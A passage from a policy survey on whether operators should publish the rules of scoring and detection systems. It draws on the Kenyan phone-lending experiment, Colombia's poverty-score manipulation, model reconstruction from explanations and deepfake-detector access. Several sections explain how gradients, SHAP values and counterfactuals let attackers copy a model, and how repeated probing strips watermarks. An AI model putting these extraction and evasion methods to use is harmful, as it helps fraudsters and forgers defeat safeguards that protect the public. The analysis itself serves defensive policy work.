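Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested disclosure in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited around Nairobi. They built a phone app modelled on the ones Kenyan lenders use to judge borrowers by their calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

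The researchers recorded how participants used their phones when they had no reason to change. To see how easily people could change their behaviour, they then paid randomly chosen participants to change one kind of phone use, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text sent. Texts were much easier to change than calls. The more adaptable participants found changes about 2.5 times as easy as the less adaptable ones.

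This let the researchers predict how people would respond to a rule:

expected change in a behaviour = its weight in the rule ÷ the cost of changing it

The standard rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent. With an estimated cost of 0.035, a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week. An alternative rule that accounted for this response deducted only 0.107 cents, which reduced the expected drop to about 3 texts. It kept nearly all the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change.

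Gaming makes predictions worse because some people do more of it than others. If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the operator could subtract that amount. But gaming can improve predictions if the people the operator wants to select find it easier to change their behaviour.

In the main test, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings a week if it guessed that they had a certain trait. The trait was a high income in some weeks, and intelligence or heavy phone use in others. The researchers randomly varied which rule the app used and whether participants could see it. Those who could see it also got a calculator that showed how changing their behaviour would affect their pay. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, averaged over the three predictions with extra weight on large gaps. The figures come from the 2020 version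 of the study.

| Rule | Participants couldn't see it | Participants could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Replacing the secret standard rule with the published alternative raised error by only 8%. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the study, reports increases of 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The true increase from switching to the published alternative could therefore plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

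Björkegren and colleagues described their 2020 estimate as an upper bound because people might also learn to game a secret rule over time. But an operator could also keep the better rule secret, which worked best in the 2020 results. Disclosure raised the error by 13% compared with keeping that rule secret. This comparison is uncertain because each figure in the table is based on about 220 to 250 weekly results.

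The experiment is strong evidence that redesigning a rule can remove much of the harm from publishing it, at least when ordinary people respond and the rewards are small. The average payment was around $3 a week. The rules used only three features and were poor at predicting income even before anyone gamed them. Professional fraudsters would have more to gain, and could use many phones. The experiment also didn't measure the benefits of people finding errors or contesting decisions.

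Before publishing, operators can try to estimate how much disclosure will increase error. The researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to change and predicted an increase of at most 4%, about half of what they then found. They also asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, how easily Kenyans could change each behaviour. The respondents ranked the behaviours fairly well but thought gaming was easier than it was. An operator that can't run an experiment could therefore ask experts, but their answers would be only a rough guide.

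### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, the officials who ran a poverty-scoring system exploited its disclosed rule. In the 1990s the government began interviewing poor households and giving each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. City families that scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. The central government designed the questionnaire and the scoring program, but local governments did the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

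Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time. There is no such gap in household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, scored with the same formula, in which people had no reason to cheat. Camacho and Conover also found no sign that officials had simply become better at finding poor neighbourhoods to interview.

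Around 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month. Of these people, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. 91% were interviewed after 1997. One local government recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them were recorded with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. In most records, the answers produced the recorded score, so the cheating usually involved falsifying the answers rather than the total.

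Local politicians had a motive, because health insurance could win votes. The jump at the cut-off was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It also seemed smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organizations, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence only suggestive. Björkegren and colleagues, citing Camacho and Conover, put the amount involved at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

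The timing makes it likely that disclosure helped officials cheat, but the study can't separate its effect from other changes because it had no comparison group of local governments that never received the formula. Families were also learning that an interview alone didn't make them eligible, so a low score became a more valuable favour. Even before officials had the formula, the number of interviews rose sharply ahead of elections.

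Redesigning the weights as in Kenya probably wouldn't have stopped this. A family would have had trouble changing its housing or schooling, but an official could easily change either on a form. Most features in the Colombian score would have looked safe to publish under Cofone and Strandburg's gaming test if the test were applied only to claimants. The officials who filled in the forms also needed oversight, but the government had told them the formula without making it easy for anyone else to check their work.

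### When disclosure breaks even

An operator can combine the effects on honest people and attackers in one comparison:

disclosure pays if: honest people wrongly flagged × share who get the mistake corrected × harm to each > fraudulent cases × loss from each missed case × fall in the detection rate

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and would cost it €2,000 each. Its detector wrongly flags 1,980 honest claimants, 2% of the total, and each suffers €500 of harm. If publishing the rule lets a quarter of them put the mistake right, it prevents

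1,980 × ¼ × €500 = €247,500

of harm. Each percentage point by which detection falls lets through another 10 fraudulent claims, at a cost of €20,000. Disclosure therefore pays unless detection falls by more than about 12.4 percentage points. If it fell from 80% to 70%, the benefit would exceed the cost by €47,500. If it fell to 65%, the cost would exceed the benefit by €52,500.

An agency would have to estimate from its own cases how much publishing the rule would reduce fraud detection. It can't take that figure from the Kenyan results, because a 9.3% increase in payment errors isn't the same as a 9.3-point fall in fraud detection, and participants who use their phones differently for a few dollars aren't much like people making false claims.

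The agency should also count only the fall in detection that publication causes. Suppose publication would reduce detection from 80% to 65%, but fraudsters would soon learn enough by themselves to reduce it to 70%. Publication is then responsible for only 5 points, and its benefit exceeds its cost. But publication might also attract new fraudsters. If detection fell to 70% and 100 more people made false claims, the agency would miss 330 frauds instead of 200. The extra 130 would cost €260,000, slightly more than the benefit.

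The share of mistakes that people get corrected matters just as much. If only 5% of wrongly flagged claimants used the published rule to get their mistake corrected, the benefit would shrink to €49,500, and a fall of 2.5 points would cancel it. An agency that publishes its weights but ignores complaints may therefore take on most of the risk of disclosure for very little benefit.

The loss from a missed case can change the answer even more. The next table keeps everything else in the example the same.

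| Loss from one missed case | Extra missed cases that cancel the benefit | Break-even fall in detection |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 124 | 12.4 points |
| €20,000 | 12 | 1.2 points |
| €200,000 | 1.2 | 0.12 points |
| €2 million | 0.12 | 0.012 points |

If each miss costs €2 million, one extra miss in every 800,000 cases would cancel the benefit of publishing. No operator could measure such a small change, so none could show that publishing was safe. This favours secrecy for detectors that look for weapons or for malware that could shut down a hospital, even if they stop many honest people.

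But the same arithmetic can favor disclosure. If outsiders who study such a detector find a fault and its operator fixes it, preventing one €2 million loss would be worth eight times as much as all the corrected mistakes in the example. For these detectors, the decision depends mainly on whether disclosure would reveal more faults to people who fix them or to people who exploit them.

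## Can the benefits be had without publishing the weights?

An operator can disclose different information about a detector to different people. It can show an auditor the weights, tell a blocked sender the reasons for that one decision, and give the public only the error rates. This is meant to give people enough information to report or contest mistakes while giving attackers little they can use.

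| Option | Who learns what | Benefit it keeps | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for auditors | An approved auditor sees the weights, code and data | Finding faults, including ones that affect whole groups | The weights, if the auditor leaks them or someone steals the auditor's password |
| Individual explanations | The person affected learns which features drove the decision | Contesting a decision | The features and, with enough explanations, often the weights |
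| Published error rates | Everyone learns how often the detector is wrong | Public pressure to fix or drop a bad detector | Little, unless the figures show which items it tends to miss |
| Delayed release | Everyone sees the weights after the operator has replaced them | Checking past decisions | Whatever the old and new detectors have in common |
| Code without weights | Everyone sees the program and usually its features | Finding programming errors | The features and algorithm, which help in building a surrogate |
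| Cryptographic proof | Everyone can check that the operator applied one fixed rule | Protection against secret exceptions | Almost nothing about the weights |

Error rates are the easiest of these to publish safely, as long as the operator doesn't publish a breakdown of the misses. A breakdown of false alarms by language would show whether a spam filter blocks more legitimate mail in Polish than in English. But the accountant would still need an explanation of why the filter blocked one particular note.

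### Working out the weights from explanations

Some explanations consist of the gradient, the slope of the score for each feature. Suppose a bank checks its customers for fraud with a linear score based on two features:

score = 2 × payments today + 5 × new recipients

One more payment adds 2 points to any customer's score, and one more new recipient adds 5. These two numbers are the weights, and a gradient explanation gives them to every customer who asks for one.

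Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that someone can reconstruct a linear model from its gradients, however many features it has. Reconstructing a logistic regression, the type of model CNAF uses for its benefit score, takes one gradient and one score.

SHAP explanations hide the weights slightly better because they compare each customer with the average. Suppose the bank's average customer makes 2 payments a day and has 0.4 new recipients, but the bank doesn't publish these averages. Two customers compare their explanations:

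| | Payments | SHAP value for payments | New recipients | SHAP value for new recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 3 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Customer B | 6 | +8 | 1 | +3 |

Customer B made three more payments than customer A, and B's SHAP value for payments is 6 points higher, so each payment adds 2 points. The customers differ by one new recipient, and their SHAP values for that feature are −2 and +3, so each new recipient adds 5 points. The customers have found both weights without knowing the averages. The same subtraction works for a linear score with hundreds of features, as long as the people pooling their explanations differ on every feature.

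The bank could withhold the numbers and name only the feature that added most to the score. A customer with three payments and one new recipient would see "payments", because the payments added 6 points and the recipient added 5. A customer with two payments and one new recipient would see "new recipients", because the payments added only 4. If the two customers compared explanations, they could work out that a new recipient counts for more than two payments but less than three. Other customers' explanations would narrow the range further.

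Explanations without numbers therefore slow an attacker down but don't stop a group from learning roughly how the features' weights compare. With many features, the group would need many more explanations. A fraud ring with dozens of accounts might collect them, though honest customers have little reason to.

### More complicated models

A neural network has no single list of weights that applies to every item, so one gradient isn't enough to copy it. Milli and colleagues designed a method for networks with one hidden layer, a set of units that each switch on for only some items. While the same units are on, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When one more unit switches on, the gradient changes by that unit's contribution.

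The attacker draws a line through the space of possible items and searches along it for the places where the gradient changes. Subtracting the gradients on either side of each change reveals one unit, but not whether that unit raises or lowers the score. The attacker then works out the missing signs from a few scores.

The number of gradients this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of units and doesn't depend on how many features the network has. An attacker who sees only scores needs more probes for each extra feature.

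Milli and colleagues also tried copying larger networks by training a surrogate to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original. On handwritten digits, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 probes that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 probes without gradients. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it took 100 probes with gradients and 10,000 without. Two deeper networks took about a tenth as many probes with gradients as without.

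Smoothing the explanations didn't help the operator. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an image, helped attackers practically as much as the raw gradient did. Keeping the network's design secret did help the operator in one case, where gradients made very little difference to an attacker who used the wrong type of surrogate model.

These results describe an unusually detailed explanation. The gradient for each image of a digit contained at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, and few operators would send that to a person whose payment they had refused. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that no type of explanation was always unsafe. In one study, an attacker with SHAP or a similar method needed only 100 probes to closely copy a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data. The same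 approach failed on images because the importance of a single pixel reveals little.

Counterfactual explanations need more care. They describe a similar item that would have received a different decision. For the toy message that scored 4.5, a counterfactual would be "without 'prize' and with 'invoice', this message would have got through". That gives the sender the easiest disguise without needing to copy the filter. Counterfactuals also help attackers who want a copy, because they show where the decision changes. Oksuz and colleagues report that Aïvodji's group used 1,000 probes to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Khouna's group recovered some decision trees exactly.

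Turning explanations off doesn't fully protect the detector, since an attacker can calculate them from its answers or from a surrogate model. Adding noise to explanations has had mixed results. Simple noise changed the accuracy of one attack by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another study, differential privacy, a more careful method that limits how much an explanation can depend on any one person's data, made counterfactual explanations nearly useless for copying a model.

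Pooling explanations can also expose the people who share them. Anyone who knows the bank's weights and averages can work out from customer B's SHAP value of +8 that B made six payments. A claimant who posts an explanation online to complain about a benefits agency could reveal their income in the same way.

An operator that gives people exact numbers from a simple linear detector should assume that attackers will learn the weights. This is acceptable for a score like CNAF's, whose features are mostly hard to change. For the payment check, the bank would do better to give the main reason in words and let the customer correct the facts behind it.

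### Who should be able to use a deepfake detector?

Detectors of AI-generated images, audio and video raise a similar problem, because the people who most need them are outside the company that built them. A journalist wants to check a suspicious video before publishing it, for example. But if anyone can use the detector, the person who made the video can use it too.

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, call this the detection dilemma: making a detector available to more people also makes it easier to evade. They developed their advice in workshops with ten people from news organizations, human rights work and technology companies, and illustrated it with invented attackers. It is reasoned judgment and not a measurement. They distinguish five levels of access, listed here from most to least open:

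1. Anyone can download the trained detector.
2. Anyone can submit as many items as they like to a detector on the operator's servers.
3. The operator publishes the design but not the weights.
4. Approved users can submit items, perhaps a limited number.
5. Only the operator uses the detector, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Publishing a trained fake-image detector can help people make better fakes, a risk that publishing a spam filter doesn't carry. Developers often train an image generator to fool a second network that looks for fakes, and a published detector can serve as that second network. Someone may then build the improved generator into a free app, which people with no technical skill can use to get past the detector.

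At the second level, Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that an attacker could defeat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by trying 1,000 variations on average. This assumes that each variation has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of evading the detector. Small changes to the same video might all fail for the same reason, or a well-chosen change might succeed much sooner.

They recommend "goldilocks exposure", which is enough access to support research and fact-checking but not so much that everyone can study the best detector. A few trusted organizations would share the strongest versions and save them for the most serious cases. Non-profit groups would vet journalists and give them limited use of weaker ones. If a journalist found something potentially very harmful, the group could have it checked with a stronger detector.

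Vetting has its own weaknesses. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a government agency that steals a newspaper reporter's password and tests its fakes on a restricted detector. The operator notices the extra traffic and locks the account, but by then the agency has learned whether its fakes get caught. They also warn that journalists in poorer countries could be left out if nobody pays for local groups to vet and train them. Some might reply that restricting access is still better than letting the detector become useless to everyone.

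Secrecy does little for a detector that already performs badly. Facebook ran a public contest for deepfake detectors in 2020. The entry that did best on Facebook's own test videos got about 83% of them right, but only about 57% of videos from real users, who weren't trying to evade the contest's detectors. The best entry on users' videos got about 65% right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

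### Watermarks and the EU's code

Detection is easier if the AI system marks its own output. EU law has required this since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. About 190 organizations had signed the code, which is a voluntary way to comply with the rules, by the end of July.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally calls for companies to mark images, audio and video in two ways. One is a digitally signed note in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. The other is a watermark, a pattern in the content that people can't perceive. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

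The two marks differ in how safely the public can check them. A digital signature has a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which doesn't help them forge it. An attacker can remove the signature by deleting the metadata, but doesn't need a checker to do that.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. With watermarks, public access to the detector does help an attacker, who can crop, compress or reword the item and resubmit it until the detector no longer finds the mark.

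The code nevertheless favours wide access. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that signatories must provide detection tools to users and researchers, among others. The law firm Freshfields adds that the tools must in principle be free, though there is an exception for some companies with fewer than a million monthly users. Companies can run the tools on servers in the EU or let people run them on their own devices. Attackers could probe a tool on their own device as often as they liked, much as they could with Chrome's phishing filter.

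Text is the main exception. Watermarks are less reliable in text, especially in short passages, so the code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts. The stated reason is the risk of wrong results, not evasion, but the restriction should reduce both. For example, teachers without access to the detector couldn't use a wrong result from it to accuse a student.

Detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked content remain optional under the code because they aren't mature enough. Leibowicz and colleagues were mainly worried about these detectors. The EU has therefore required access to detectors where a company can add a mark, but left open who should be able to use the less reliable ones for unmarked content.

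### X publishes its code but not its weights

X (formerly Twitter) took a different approach to partial disclosure with its "For You" feed. The feed ranks posts instead of flagging them, but its score is built much like the toy filter's, and people have strong reasons to game it. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the company released the code on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish it and update it every four weeks.

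X (2026) describes the calculation in the documentation. A neural network predicts how likely a reader is to do each of 15 things, such as liking, sharing or reporting a post. The program then combines the predictions:

final score = sum of (weight × probability of each action)

The documentation lists the actions and says that likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. It doesn't give the values. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the company said it left them out "for security reasons".

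Twitter had published these weights in 2023, when a reply was worth 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Those numbers were an obvious guide for anyone who wanted to fake conversations. But shortly after the release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* judged it too early to tell whether gaming had become easier. It argued that the risk didn't justify secrecy in principle, since a platform can look for gaming and change its ranking. In citing security, X didn't say which attack it had in mind, or whether it also wanted to keep the values from competitors.

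Withholding the values only partly protects X. Someone who wants to suppress a rival's posts can see that organizing many reports might help, even without knowing the exact weight of a report. But the score uses the network's predictions of reports, so real reports would affect it only as far as they changed those predictions.

The researchers Engadget interviewed thought the release was of little use for oversight. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted" and said outsiders couldn't audit the feed with it. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said he had the code but not the model needed to run it. The training data was also missing, so nobody could check it for bias.

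On 15 May, X dealt with one of these complaints by adding a small trained model, so people can now run the program from start to finish. It also added code for a service that detects spam, among other things. But the small model may rank posts differently from the one X uses, so its mistakes aren't good evidence of mistakes in the real feed.

Code without weights seems to have misled some honest users too. Engadget found that posts offering advice on going viral had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. Thickstun said the advice couldn't have come from what X had released. As in the lending simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, people who see only part of a rule may change their behaviour without benefiting.

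### Releasing old weights

X could have published the values it had been using a year earlier. Publishing after a delay lets researchers and courts examine past decisions, and it does the operator little harm if the detector has changed enough since then.

Google retrains its phishing filter daily on three months of data, which gives a sense of how long the delay might need to be. Versions a day apart share nearly all their training data, and the overlap disappears only after three months. Even then, many of the weights could be similar, because phishing pages still collect passwords in much the same way.

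Before choosing how long to delay publication, an operator can build disguises using weights that are one, three and twelve months old and see how many get past the current detector. If disguises built with the oldest weights still work well, waiting another year may not help. This test would not measure the risk of poisoning, which depends more on the features, the source of the labels and the retraining schedule. These may stay the same for years.

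Delayed publication also comes too late for some of the people affected. A claimant who wants to stop an agency from recovering a payment needs the reasons before the deadline to appeal. An operator could explain the decision to them immediately and publish the full weights later.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Cryptography offers a way to check an operator's conduct without learning its rule. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll described the idea in his talk *Accountable Algorithms*. Applied to the toy filter, it would work roughly as follows:

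1. The operator combines the filter's weights with a long random number, calculates a hash of the result, and publishes the hash. This is called a commitment, because the operator can't later substitute different weights without changing the hash.
2. Each time the filter decides on a message, the operator also produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data showing that the committed weights lead to that decision, without revealing anything else about them.
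3. The sender, or anyone else with the message, runs a program that checks the proof against the published hash.

The random number prevents the attack that Liang and colleagues used on the hashed features of Chrome's filter, because an attacker would have to guess both the weights and the random number.

With such a system, the accountant would know that the operator had used the same rule for them as for everyone else and hadn't rewritten it after they complained. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes using these proofs to build a log of decisions that the public can check for tampering. An operator could also prove facts about the rule, for example that nationality has a weight of zero.

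*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to court orders for surveillance, where even the existence of a decision may have to stay secret. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done, prove that their actions are consistent with one another, and calculate overall statistics without revealing individual cases.

The proofs take a lot of computing power. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its account of a system for proving how an operator trained a model, says researchers still need to reduce the computation and extend the system beyond logistic regression. A system limited to logistic regression would be enough for a score like CNAF's but not for a large neural network.

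A proof also shows only that the operator followed its rule, not that the rule is a good one or that the facts entered were true. Most of the falsified records in Colombia would have passed, because officials had invented the answers rather than the scores. The accountant would still not know that the word "urgent" had raised the score.

Someone also has to decide which facts the operator should prove. If nobody thinks to ask about a variable, the operator won't prove anything about it, whereas a person reading published weights may notice something unexpected. Attackers gain very little, since they can still probe the detector but learn nothing new from the proofs. Cryptographic proof is therefore most useful alongside audits and explanations.

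### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation, though not usually to the weights. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. She had failed an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) says her credit score was good.

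The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes its judgment in C-203/22, which requires companies to explain an automated decision so that the person affected can understand and challenge it. A detailed account of every step wouldn't be enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*, because it isn't concise or easy to understand. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says a company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm.

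Publishing the weights would therefore be neither required nor sufficient. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, which can show a spammer exactly how to change a message to get it past a filter. It is much less risky for credit scores, because applicants can't easily change their debts or payment history. The right also applies only to automated decisions with serious effects on people, so it would rarely cover a blocked email.

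If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that an Austrian provision had generally denied people access where it would endanger a trade secret, and that the ECJ found this contrary to EU law.

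Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and say whether it used automated tools. It doesn't have to list features or weights. The duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial content sent in large volumes, which includes much spam. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously weaken its security or reveal trade secrets.

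The EU's AI Act gives the public less information about systems used by police and border authorities. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, operators will have to enter many such systems in an EU database. Article 49 puts those used in law enforcement, migration and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Those authorities can find out that a system exists and ask about it, but a person it flags can't look it up.

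American and British law let agencies withhold more. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts police techniques if disclosure could help people break the law, and the tax code protects the standards for choosing returns to audit if releasing them would seriously harm enforcement. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information whose release would hinder crime detection or tax collection, but the agency must also consider whether the public interest favours release. All of these rules take the risk of gaming into account, but none requires an agency to measure how much disclosure would help someone evade the detector.

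### Can outsiders rely on auditors?

Auditors could provide many of the benefits of openness at little risk, but only if they are independent and the operator gives them full access. If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the public has to trust both of them, because the operator can replace an auditor who is too critical, limit the audit to harmless questions, or use a confidentiality agreement to keep the results private.

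The operator may also dispute the findings, as CNAF did with its own statisticians' study. Outsiders could argue back because they had the study and, by then, the weights, neither of which they would have had with a confidential audit.

People who favour secrecy worry about the opposite problem, that auditors will reveal too much. Each auditor is another person who could leak the weights, and even a report that leaves them out can help attackers. If an auditor publishes the finding that a malware scanner skips files above a certain size, malware authors can learn from it that larger files will escape scanning.

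Some of these risks are easy to reduce. A court or regulator can appoint the auditor and set the questions, while the operator pays a fixed fee. The auditor can work on the operator's computers and take away only the results. If the auditor finds a fault that attackers could use, it can do what software researchers commonly do, which is to tell the company privately and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. The deadline gives the operator time to fix the fault and a reason not to ignore it.

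The 90-day deadline works less well for detectors than for ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix the scanner's size limit in that time. But if the auditor finds that a fraud check relies mostly on features that anyone can change, the operator may need years to find better ones. Publishing after 90 days would then help fraudsters, and waiting indefinitely would leave honest customers with a poor detector they cannot question. Meanwhile, a regulator could disclose how many people are wrongly refused and what progress the operator is making, while keeping the weak features secret.
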